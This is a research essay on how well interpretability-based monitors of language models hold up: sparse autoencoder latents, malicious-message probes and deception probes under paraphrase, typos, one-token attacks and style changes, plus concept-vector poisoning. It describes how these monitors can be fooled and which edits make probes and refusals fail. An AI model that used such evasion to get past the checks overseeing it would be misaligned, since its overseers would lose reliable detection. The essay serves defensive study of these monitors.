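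Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on several models and measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, latents active on at least half of the data stayed active 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of the data, stayed active 47% to 65% of the time, depending on the autoencoder and the set of paraphrases. The rate for rare latents varied considerably between models, at 65% to 67% in Gemma-2-9B and 93% to 99% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

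Active latents closer to the cut-off were more likely to drop out. In GPT-2, paraphrasing switched off 94.1% of those nearest the cut-off and 0.6% of those farthest from it. This fits the synonym result, since the strongest latents are the farthest above the cut-off. Huang and colleagues also examined 49 cases in which a rare latent dropped out of the active set in an autoencoder that keeps 128 latents. After paraphrasing, the median rank of these latents was 158, just outside the active set. Ordinary rewording seems mostly to push latents slightly below the cut-off, whereas the published attack examples include latents that fell by thousands of places. Recording each latent's score should therefore help more with rewording than with attacks.

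Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the autoencoder, although they had trained it to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. A monitor applied to one token at a time might give different rates. They also excluded from the comparison any latent active on less than 0.5% of the data. A latent for something as specific as deception about test results could easily be that rare.

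Some rare latents may also switch off correctly, because they track exact words or grammar that the paraphrase changed, a possibility Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained autoencoders repeatedly and found that the latents that did not reappear were mostly rare ones that responded to surface form, and that they contributed little to reconstruction. If many of the latents that paraphrases switch off are of this type, the loss matters less to an auditor than the raw rates suggest.

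Latents that have a clear concept can still miss similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model examples of text that activated a latent, asked it to write similar texts and checked whether the latent was active on them. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that did not activate the latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

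About 94% of the well-labelled latents passed that test, which is more encouraging than the results for rare latents in GPT-2. But Tian and colleagues had already removed many difficult cases, keeping only 2,061 of 10,000 latents. They dropped those that were too rare or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The new texts were also similar in content but not paraphrases, so the two studies measure related but different kinds of reliability.

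These experiments give an auditor more reason to trust one strong latent than a complete list of active latents when the wording changes by accident. Someone who compares two texts by their top latents should expect a large difference even if the texts differ only by synonyms. Strong latents have less of an advantage when an attacker changes the text. In the first version of Li and colleagues' study, attacks switched off about a quarter to a third of them.

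The gap between synonyms and attacks is also hard to interpret because a synonym fits the sentence, while the attacks often insert a word that does not, including programming terms such as "UITableView". Inserting unrelated words chosen at random would be a useful third comparison. If random words reduced overlap nearly as much as the search did, the latents would be sensitive to any out-of-place word, and an ordinary typing or copying error could mislead a monitor. If random words reduced overlap much less, the damage would depend on having an attacker.

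### Whether the model kept the content

An attack on latents might work by confusing the language model itself. To check for this, Li and colleagues asked each model what the text was about before and after the attack, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the answer had changed notably. In the first version, the answer did not change notably in 94% to 100% of the successful one-token attacks they sampled.

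This is decent evidence that the models could still identify the general topic, but it isn't fully independent, because the researchers had used the same test to decide how many tokens an attack could change. A topic summary is also a coarse measure. One successful edit changed "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August". A model could describe both headlines as being about a decline, and a judge might see no notable difference between the two descriptions even though the headlines have different meanings.

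The revised version includes a control that tests whether probes can still detect each dataset's concept after an attack on the latents. The share of cases that the probes missed rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The activations therefore still contained information about the concept that a linear readout could find, even though the list of active latents had changed greatly.

This result suggests that the sparse autoencoder is at fault, rather than that the model's representation collapses, but it applies only to coarse content. A concept shared by a whole dataset probably leaves traces in many words, so one new token is unlikely to remove it. The latents that disappeared may have represented finer details, which the probes did not test for.

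The control is also very weak evidence of how well probes resist attacks. Changing the activation by Δh changes a probe's score by w · Δh, so even a large Δh can leave the score almost unchanged if it is nearly perpendicular to w. The search chose tokens to disturb the autoencoder's latents, without using w. For the probe, the edit was therefore closer to random noise than to an attack, and random changes typically move a linear score far less than an attack does. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same single token to lower the probe's score.

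Even the small increase in misses could matter for a monitor. If the share of harmful texts a probe missed rose from 1% to 5.5% after the attack, it would miss more than five times as many, even though nobody had tried to fool the probe.

In the revised abstract, Li and colleagues write that the attacks work "without notably affecting the base LLM's activations". This can't be literally true, because the encoder is a fixed function and the same activation always gives the same latents. When a latent falls from 16th place to 11,918th, the activation has almost certainly moved considerably. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the activation kept enough information for the model to name the topic and for a probe to detect the dataset's concept. One could measure how much the model's representation changed by comparing how far the activation moved with the distance between the activations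 of two unrelated texts.

### Whether one edit keeps the meaning

The claim that latents change while meaning stays the same depends on the edits being harmless. Li and colleagues' assumption that edit distance tracks distance in meaning has a precise form. If d_c is the distance between two texts' true lists of concepts, there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all pairs of texts,

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

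This is a bi-Lipschitz condition. The left side requires any difference in wording to produce at least a proportional difference in meaning. Exact paraphrases violate this requirement because d_c is 0 while L₁ · d_x is positive.

The right side can be true but gives no useful protection. Adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so if a reversal counts as a distance of 1, L₂ must be at least 1. A limit of one edit then allows any change in meaning up to a complete reversal.

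Li and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that small changes to a text typically shift its meaning only slightly. That is reasonable for random edits, but the test searches for the edits that change the latents most. If latents track meaning at all, those edits will tend to be the ones that change the meaning most. Even a perfect autoencoder would therefore show a large fall in overlap, because the search would find an edit that changes the meaning as much as adding "not" does. The measured change should be compared with how far a perfect autoencoder's latents would have moved, which nobody knows.

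The published examples suggest that these attacks can change a text's meaning. In six of eight examples of population-level attacks, the new token replaced a word. "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" lost the word "Depot", and "Hypothesis" replaced "ethics" in a sentence about aesthetics meeting ethics. A reader could guess some of the missing words, but replacing "sales" with "defenses" gives the headline a new meaning, so a good readout should change too. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a successful attack changed the meaning. Tian and colleagues had people check their texts without knowing the source, and a similar check here would have answered that question.

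The objection is much weaker for attacks that add a token at the end, since all the original words remain. In one example, a request for a threatening letter kept only 20.2% of its top latents after the search added "MyBatis", the name of some database software. In the first version, untargeted attacks that added a token reduced overlap more (to between 10.9% and 17.6%) than those that replaced one (to between 15.4% and 26.4%), for both models and on both datasets. The main result therefore doesn't depend on edits that remove a word.

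An added word is part of the text, so if a sentence about philosophy ends with a programming term, a latent for programming should become active. The failure is when latents for the original content switch off. The overlap ratio does not distinguish these two changes, because a new latent can push an old one out of the top k while the old one is still active. An auditor would also want a count of the original latents that fell to zero.

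Edits found by attacking one model also reduced overlap in another, although they were less effective there. This would make sense if the models store concepts in similar arrangements, as in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues. But an edit that changed the text's meaning should also affect every competent model, so this transfer is not clear evidence of a shared flaw.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason to distinguish edit distance from change in meaning. They altered 1,000 prompts in ways meant to leave the underlying request unchanged and examined 27 autoencoders for eight language models. Some edits added an irrelevant sentence or wrapped the prompt in a new format, and others changed punctuation or individual words. In every autoencoder, added context and formatting caused larger consistent changes in latents than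 the local edits.

Adding a sentence also takes more edits than moving a comma. The latents in this experiment therefore changed more when more of the text changed, even though the request was the same. Edit distance seems to track changes in the latents better than changes in meaning here, but it tracks the latents only imprecisely. When Mei and Ma made each kind of change progressively stronger, the rank correlation between its strength and the size of the latent shift was 0.95 for punctuation but only 0.50 for format wrappers. Their score covers selected latents that tend to shift in a consistent direction, so it can't be converted into a share of latents switched on or off.

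*Invariant Atoms* (2026) instead builds insensitivity to wording into the tool. It learns directions that describe how the activations of two texts differ when the meaning changes, and suppresses differences that come from rewording. This requires examples of both kinds of change, so someone still has to decide which edits preserve meaning. That decision is explicit, so people can check it, whereas counting tokens leaves it implicit.

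### The choice of pairs, the added instruction and the averages

Li and colleagues chose their 200 pairs because the two texts had few top latents in common, which left room for a targeted attack to increase the overlap. This choice hardly affects the untargeted results, which compare a text with its own edited version, but it makes the targeted results harder to interpret. A rise from 29% to 58% doubles the overlap, but the same 29-point rise from 50% would increase it by only 58%. Some of the rise may also be regression to the mean. If overlap varies randomly with wording, pairs chosen for unusually low overlap will tend to have a higher overlap after almost any edit. To measure this effect, one could replace words in x₁ with synonyms and see whether its overlap with x₂ rises.

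The researchers also read the latents at an unusual position. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text, including any added token, and read the latents at the last position. This position is useful because the model must gather the topic of the whole sentence there to predict the next word. But the latents there may also represent the word the model is about to predict, so a small change in that prediction could change them. The shared phrase may also explain why unrelated texts have about 30% of their top latents in common. Mei and Ma's experiment adds to the concern, since added context and formatting changed latents the most.

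A case study by Li and colleagues suggests that the instruction is not the main cause of the fragility. Without the instruction, they attacked two latents from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing labelled latents. One was supposed to respond to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It was active on "hurled" in a sentence about a man who had been stabbed several times and threw a radio at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", even though nothing about the throwing had changed.

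This is a good example of the failure that worries auditors, but it comes from only two latents, and their descriptions are doubtful. The "hurled" latent was also active on "radio" and "post" in the same sentence. The other was supposed to respond to words such as "was", "has" and "is", but was also active on "blood" and "lipids". Li and colleagues call both latents highly interpretable. If we don't know which concept a latent represented, it is hard to tell whether an attack has hidden that concept.

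For replacements, they searched at each position in the text and averaged the results. An attacker needs only one good position, so the average understates what an attacker could do. It can also overstate the effect of edits that preserve meaning, because it includes positions where replacing the word changes the meaning. A more useful analysis would first exclude edits that human judges say change the meaning, then report both the average and the worst remaining position for each text.

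### How the conclusion changed, and what others have found since

In the first version, Li and colleagues concluded that current autoencoders were not robust enough to interpret and monitor language models reliably. In the revised abstract, they say that the latents might be unsuitable for monitoring and oversight "without further denoising or postprocessing". They still describe the latents as fragile, but the added condition leaves open that such processing could fix them. The new title is also more neutral because it drops the word "illusions".

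The revised conclusion fits the evidence better. If probes can still find a concept after an attack has changed the latents, a better way of reading the same activation might find it too. But a repair that works against existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how the monitor cleans up its latents, because the attacker can include that step when searching for an attack.

No other group appears to have published a replication of the attack by early October 2026. Later papers that cite the study, such as those by Saiyed and colleagues and by Mei and Ma, address different questions. Several groups using different models and methods have now found evidence of the ordinary instability of latents. The evidence that a deliberate search has a much larger effect still comes from one group's experiments with three models, none larger than 9 billion parameters.

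Huang and colleagues tested a way to keep latents active when a text is paraphrased. During training, they added a penalty whenever a latent that was active on a text failed to score clearly above its closest competitors on a paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, the share of rare GPT-2 latents that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Paraphrasing still switched off a rare latent almost half the time. The penalty gave no improvement in Gemma-2-9B, where the share went from 64.7% to 63.9%.

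## Do probes fail on text the model still understands?

Li and colleagues chose edits to disturb an autoencoder's latents rather than linear probes, and the probes still detected the concept in nearly all cases. But a probe often reads the activation at a single token, such as the last one in a message, so an edit next to that token could do much more damage. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the security firm Zenity, tested this with ordinary typing mistakes in *Latent Undertow*. Their probes detect malicious messages, such as requests for harmful help and prompt injections (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions).

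### How far a typo turns an activation

David and colleagues first measured the effect of typos on activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In 100 prompts, they replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, using only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged. At the misspelled token, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same. Within about ten tokens, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size.

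The angle limits how much a linear probe's score can change. Two activations of length R at an angle θ form the equal sides of a triangle, and the distance between them is the third side, 2R sin(θ/2). If s and s′ are the scores before and after the edit, then

|s′ − s| ≤ ‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2)

Suppose R is 10, the probe's weight vector has length 1, and a malicious message scores 1.5 above the threshold. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of a message turned the final activation by 4.7° on average. A turn of that size can lower the score by at most 20 × sin(2.35°), or 0.82, so the probe would still detect the message. Replacing a final question mark with a slash turned the activation by 26.4°. For that turn the limit is 4.57, so the probe could miss the message.

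The score reaches this limit only if the activation moves exactly along w. Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a move of 4.57 in a random direction would typically change the score by only 4.57/√4096, or about 0.07. A large rotation therefore doesn't show that the probe fails.

Single edits, except for the slash, rotated the final activation by 3° to 8°, while the final activations of different prompts were 34.6° apart on average. In their discussion, David and colleagues give 43° to 56° as the rotation at the end of the message, but those figures are for the misspelled token.

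A typo near the end of a short message can have a larger effect. For example, the final activation for "What is the capital of Crance?" was rotated 44.2° from the one for the correct spelling. Llama replied that the user probably meant France, then named Paris. A change in the activation is expected here, because the model was about to comment on the spelling.

### A large loss that barely shows in the AUC

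To test whether such rotations matter in practice, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's activations at the last token of each message. They used 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets, and about a third of the messages were malicious. They then made up to five edits to each test message: typos in two words, a misplaced capital letter and two changes to the final punctuation. These edits altered an average of 3.3 characters per message.

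People make all of these mistakes, but David and colleagues do not claim the combination is typical. Most of the edits are also close to the token the probe reads, so the test is harder than one with the same number of typos at random positions.

Typos cut the probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 97.4% to 85.4%, but lowered its AUC only from 0.998 to 0.9925. The AUC fell less because it averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. The loss was 12 points at 1% false alarms but only 2.8 points at 5%, and at much higher rates the probe still catches almost everything. If the loss was 12 points up to 1% and shrank steadily to 2.8 points at 5%, that range would account for roughly 0.4 of the 0.55 percentage points by which the average fell. Most of the damage is therefore at false-alarm rates below 5%, where a monitor has to operate.

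The damage was also uneven across messages. The probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, hardly changed for the typical malicious message but fell by 0.49 or more for one in twenty. Some harmless messages scored higher than before, so lowering the threshold to catch the missed cases would cause more false alarms. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 96.7% of the altered malicious messages, slightly less than it had caught of the originals at a 1% rate.

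Some small disturbances do less harm. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), changing the batch size or numerical precision with which a model processes a prompt flips fewer than one probe verdict in a thousand. The change in overall accuracy understated the number of flipped verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because new errors and corrected ones cancel out. Comparing verdicts message by message avoids this problem.

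### Whether the model still understood the message

David and colleagues also tested whether the models still understood the altered messages. They gave the three models 100 prompts, half of them harmful, in their original form, with the light typos described above, and with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the replies and judged that the model had interpreted both versions as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. But it judged that the replies had substantially the same content, depth and decision to help or refuse in only 76.6% of the pairs.

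These averages hide a large difference between light and heavy typos. The ranges below cover the three models and both types of prompt.

| Judged to be the same | Light typos | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| The request as the model understood it | 96–100% | 84–98% |
| The reply | 82–96% | 50–76% |

Llama still interpreted 98% of the harmful prompts as the same request after light typos were added. This is fairly good evidence that the probe failed at its own task, because David and colleagues had trained it to detect the user's intent. It is not conclusive, since the judge had to infer the model's understanding from its replies, and a short refusal reveals little about it.

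The evidence that Llama's behaviour stayed the same is weaker. Its replies to 18% of the lightly altered harmful prompts were not equivalent to its replies to the originals, while the probe's detection rate fell by only 12 points. The two figures come from different sets of messages, and David and colleagues did not check whether the messages the probe missed were also the ones that changed Llama's reply. Llama could therefore, in principle, have treated every missed message differently from its original.

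The model's refusals were also fragile. Among 294 harmful pairs, typos moved 15 replies towards compliance and 12 from compliance to refusal or a more cautious answer. Most of these changes occurred when every second word had a typo. A user who makes enough typos might therefore get past both the probe and the model's own safeguards.

Equivalent replies would not prove that the model had processed both versions the same way. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that damage to the output and damage to the activations did not always occur together in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. They also note that a typo can change how a model splits a word into tokens, so the activations no longer line up position by position. David and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured rotations, but not when they tested the probes.

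### Reading elsewhere and training on typos

The effect of a typo fades within a few tokens, so a probe that reads other positions might avoid it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that combine many positions (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). An attention probe averages over the tokens, with learned weights that favour the relevant ones. A MultiMax probe has several scoring units, called heads, and sums each head's highest score on any token, so that a short harmful passage isn't diluted in a long text.

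David and colleagues compared these probes with three simpler ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Probe | Tokens it reads | Light typos near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last one | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear | Average of the last 16 | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network | All, with equal weight | −0.3 | −16.8 |
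| Attention | All, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | All, using the highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

For light typos, reading the whole message almost eliminated the loss. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so the improvement came from reading more positions rather than from a more flexible classifier.

Heavy typos leave much less intact text. The network that weighted all tokens equally could not give damaged tokens less weight, and it lost more than twice as much performance as the single-token linear probe. Attention and MultiMax probes lost less than that network because they can rely on a few informative tokens. The single-token probe lost less from heavy typos than from light ones, probably because the heavy version did not change the final punctuation. Heavy typos also changed the models' replies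 most often, so some of these losses may reflect real changes in how the models processed the text.

Another repair keeps the single-token probe but trains it on messages with random combinations of mistakes. This raised its detection rate on lightly altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%, still 3.7 points below its rate on the originals. Developers who use this method have to anticipate the mistakes users will make.

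The best repair for a single-token probe was to add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the message and read the activation at the end of that text. The system discards the added text before replying, so it doesn't affect the reply. After retraining at the new position, the probe detected 99.3% of the original malicious messages and 98.7% of those with light typos. The repair added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. Distance from the typo explains part of the gain. Putting the fixed text in a separate system message instead of the user's message also roughly halved the remaining rotation.

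### Text from a source the probe has never seen

In all the probe tests so far, the training and test messages came from the same 29 datasets. David and colleagues also left out one dataset at a time, training on the other 28 and testing on the one left out. Only seven datasets contained both malicious and harmless messages, which the AUC requires. On those seven, the linear probe's average AUC was 0.81, and the best of the other probes, the attention probe, reached 0.92. The linear probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms was only 38.9%, even with no typos added to the messages.

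This figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier 97.4%, which covers all the datasets together. Even so, a new source of text seems to have done far more damage than the typos.

Light typos lowered the detection rate on unfamiliar datasets by a further 3.5 points on average. This drop is smaller than the earlier 12 points partly because the probe was already missing most of the malicious messages in some datasets. On two datasets where the probe still worked well, typos lowered the rate by 8.1 and 11.2 points. Adding the fixed text had nearly eliminated the typo problem on familiar data, but it did not reduce the problem on unfamiliar data. There, it raised the average detection rate on unaltered messages from 38.9% to 47.2%, but typos then lowered the rate by 4.5 points.

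Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, had already found a similar gap in four models. Holding out whole datasets lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 with Llama-3.1-8B, and the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models. The results were also hard to predict. At a fixed threshold, probes caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unfamiliar dataset with Llama's activations, but none with Qwen-3.5-2B's.

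One possible cause is that many datasets contain only malicious or only harmless messages, so a probe can succeed by recognising which dataset a message came from. For example, it might classify anything formatted like an office email as harmless because the training emails were. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a message's dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time, which shows that this shortcut is available.

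Information about which dataset a text came from is hard to remove without also removing information about malicious intent. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap. Switching off 14 suspicious latents changed the AUC of a probe built on them by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

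*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that such probes rely on phrasing. It tested probes on four sets of malicious prompts and on cleaned versions that controlled for patterns of wording. In one series of tests, accuracy was at least 99.3% on the originals but between 18% and 37% on the cleaned versions. The probes had mainly learned typical forms of instruction and trigger words, which are useful on familiar data but easy to separate from a prompt's intent.

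Changing the fixed text can recover some of the loss on unfamiliar datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared several versions of the text on 13 of the 29 datasets from the typo experiments, using Llama-3.1-8B and two other models. The table gives the average percentage-point change in detection rate, at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
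|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to read the message carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Asks it to classify the message as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Asks it to classify the message as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

For Llama, naming the classes raised the average detection rate from about 31% to 50%. The meaningless labels A and B raised the AUC almost as much as the class names did (3.6 points compared with 3.8), but they lowered the detection rate. Again, the AUC does not show a difference that would matter to a monitor's operator.

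Neutral text lowered Llama's detection rate in this study but raised it in the earlier one. The two studies used different selections of datasets and different harmless messages for comparison, so developers should test any added text in the setting where they plan to use it. David and Fomin leave the mechanism open and do not claim that their improved probes detect harmfulness itself. Asking a model to classify a message may lead it to prepare an answer, and the probes may be detecting that answer.

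### Deception probes and changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined a similar problem in models' replies. Four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once instructed to be honest and once instructed to give a false answer. Linear probes on the activation at the reply's last token distinguished the two conditions with an AUC of at least 0.998 at every size.

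Kumar then added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, Shakespeare, a five-year-old, an academic or a robot. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies. The table gives the AUC of the original probes on these replies.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Best of the eight styles | 0.820 | 0.865 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
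| Worst of the eight styles | 0.499 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.429 |
| Average of the eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the largest model, the probe did no better than guessing on average. Kumar suggests that the probes had learned surface signs of the two conditions, such as shorter or more hesitant replies, and that larger models overwrite these signs because they follow style instructions more faithfully. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but it doesn't explain why the probe did worse on the 1B model than on the 4B model, since the 1B model followed the style instructions poorly.

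Training on varied styles appeared to solve the problem. Kumar added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. Their average AUC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data was the only reason the larger model's probe failed.

The results do not support such a strong conclusion. In this second experiment, the probe for the 27B model read layer 34 instead of layer 27. At the new layer, a probe trained without any styled replies had an average AUC of 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 on them in the first experiment. The varied training data raised the AUC by only 0.062, so most of the recovery seems to have come from the change of layer. The 4B model's probe trained without styled replies also improved between experiments, from 0.78 to 0.92 on these styles, and Kumar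 does not explain why.

It is also doubtful that the probes detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive replies may have contained the right answer despite the instruction to lie. In the 4B and 27B models, the probes separated these replies from honest ones as well as they separated actual falsehoods, with AUCs of at least 0.998. The probes therefore respond to something that accompanies an instruction to deceive, whether or not the model follows it. Kumar notes that this could be an intention to deceive or a trace of the prompt.

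The probes also transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. On a dataset where the model's answers contradicted its estimated beliefs, the 27B probe trained on factual questions had an AUC of 0.147, meaning it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

Kumar also argues that deception has no single direction, because a probe restricted to the direction in which activations vary most had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But the full linear probes each measure a single direction too, given by their weights, and they were nearly perfect on the same data. The test shows only that the direction that detects deception isn't the one with the most variation. The poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a single direction for all deception.

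Kumar tested stylistic changes, and David and colleagues tested typos, but none of them searched for the changes that would most mislead a probe. Their results therefore measure how probes perform under fairly ordinary variation and set no upper limit on the damage an attacker could do. Chan and colleagues used gradients to choose replacement tokens for GPT-2, and these tokens disrupted its outputs and activations more than random replacements at the same positions did.

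### Position, training data or concept

The probe failed on lightly misspelled messages mostly because of the token position it read. Reading from a different position or combining several positions reduced the loss from 12 points to less than one, so the model's representation still held the information that the single-token probe had missed. The choice of layer seems to have mattered just as much for the deception probes.

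Position explains less of the failure on unfamiliar datasets, since even probes that read every token did badly there. The training data are a more likely cause. David and Fomin subtracted the average activation of harmless messages from that of malicious messages, using all sources of attacks except one. Without any added text, the resulting direction separated the held-out attacks from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen, so malicious messages from different sources share something that a simple readout can find. In Gemma, the AUC was only 0.74, but it rose to about 0.93 with added text.

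They may still share a way of phrasing instructions rather than malicious intent. "Malicious" is also a broad label, covering scams, prompt injections and requests for dangerous information, and a model may have no single concept that unites them. If so, more varied training data would help a probe recognise more types of attack but would not make it a general detector of malice.

The existing experiments cannot separate these possibilities because their labels often coincide with the source of a message or the instruction given to the model. A better test would use harmful and harmless requests with closely matched wording, taken from many sources. For deception, it would need lies that a model tells without being instructed to, alongside honest answers in the same style. If probes trained on this data still failed on new sources, the problem would more likely be the concept itself.

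## Does a concept have one stable direction inside the model?

A probe can also fail on new text because the model has no single direction for the concept. Researchers who use linear probes or concept directions assume that one direction separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, and that they will find roughly the same direction whichever examples they use. These assumptions were first tested on image classifiers. Most of the work on language models concerns the direction that separates true statements from false ones.

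### How TCAV scores a concept

Kim and colleagues called their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. For each zebra picture x, the rate at which the zebra score rises along the direction for stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation, h is the part of the network that turns the activation into a zebra score, and v is the concept direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

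Kim and colleagues refit a direction against many random batches and use a t-test to check whether its average score differs from 0.5, the value expected of a meaningless direction. Because the striped pictures stay the same in every refit, the test can detect that a direction depends on which random pictures were sampled, but not that something is wrong with the striped ones.

Related concepts also have overlapping directions. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. They consider this sorting useful for finding biases in the example pictures.

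### Changing the pictures that define a concept

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked the concept pictures themselves. Researchers often share and reuse collections of such pictures, so one altered collection could mislead many analyses. The attack first computes μ, the average activation of 1,000 unrelated pictures. It then uses PGD to find a perturbation δ for each concept picture that minimises

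‖f(x + δ) − μ‖

with no pixel changing by more than 8/255. A person still sees stripes, but the network's activation resembles that of an unrelated picture. A direction fitted to the altered pictures no longer points towards stripes.

The main test used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 40 striped pictures and 70 batches of random ones. Brown and Kvinge reported the average value of S instead of the share of positive values. For stripes and zebras, the attack lowered this average at four layers from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. The drop was consistent across the batches, so refitting against new random pictures would not have exposed the attack.

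A targeted version replaces μ with the average activation for another concept. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis to move their activations towards those of a honeycomb texture, and the corgi direction's score for the class "honeycomb" rose at every layer. Someone using those pictures would conclude that the network recognises honeycombs partly by their resemblance to corgis. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the user will study. Perturbations designed on InceptionV1 also lowered the stripe scores in MobileNetV2 and in all but one of the tested blocks of a vision transformer.

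The attack leaves the network unchanged, and the network presumably still uses stripes to recognise zebras. The error is in assuming that a picture that looks striped to a person also produces activations like those of striped objects. The altered pictures do not, and the fitting step correctly reflects that. Likewise, someone who can edit a deception probe's training examples might redirect the probe without changing the model it monitors.

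Brown and Kvinge also added Gaussian noise to the striped pictures, and concluded that these methods are brittle even without an attacker. The noise lowered the score by 0.28 at one layer (from 0.90 to 0.62), but by only 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 at the other three. The evidence for brittleness under noise therefore comes mostly from one layer, while the attack worked at all four.

### Choosing examples without the concept

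A concept direction depends just as much on the examples that lack the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this mathematically. In the simplest method, the direction is the average activation of the concept examples minus the average of the others. If the two groups have true means μ₁ and μ₀, covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, and n₁ and n₀ examples, the direction v satisfies

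E[v] = μ₁ − μ₀

Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀

The covariance shrinks as the researcher adds examples, so the direction varies less between samples. The expected direction does not change, and it still depends on μ₀, the average over the examples the researcher chose as "not the concept".

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for stripes and one for outdoor scenes, and the striped pictures average (1, 1) because most show zebras on grassland. If the comparison pictures average (0, 0), the expected direction for stripes is (1, 1), which weights outdoor scenes as heavily as stripes. If the comparison pictures are outdoor scenes without stripes, which average (0, 1), the expected direction is (1, 0). The two directions are 45° apart, and adding examples won't bring them closer. Neither will refitting against new batches if every batch comes from the same pool.

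Changing the fitting method may not help. Schnoor and colleagues showed that a newer method, FastCAV, gives a vector with the same direction and half the length when the two groups are equal in size. Ridge regression, a linear fit that penalizes large weights, also approaches that direction as the penalty grows.

One attack illustrates the danger by manipulating a concept direction until S has the wrong sign for chosen classes. It shifted the values of S for three classes at one layer of a ResNet-18. The demonstration is weak because the attack works on activations, and real pictures might not be able to produce the activations it needs. The paper presents the attack as a worst case and leaves a general study of robustness to future work. The formula for the expected direction is a better reason for concern than the attack.

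### Fitting directions to perturbed examples

Perturbations can also make directions more consistent. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) fitted directions for parts of animals, using random noise as the comparison examples. They then measured each direction's recall, the share of relevant test pictures it retrieved. In the image classifier VGG16, a direction for cats' tails retrieved from 18% to 86% of the cat pictures, depending only on the random seed.

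Their remedy perturbs every example before fitting, using one step like FGSM but in the direction that raises the score of the class the network already predicts. This should push the two groups of activations further apart. The method also averages the directions from ten separate fits.

| Concept in VGG16 | Ordinary recall (standard deviation) | Recall with the remedy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
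| Fins | 18.4% (11.1) | 76.8% (3.4) |
| Tails | 51.9% (20.9) | 80.6% (6.4) |
| Fur | 42.9% (10.6) | 56.4% (4.0) |

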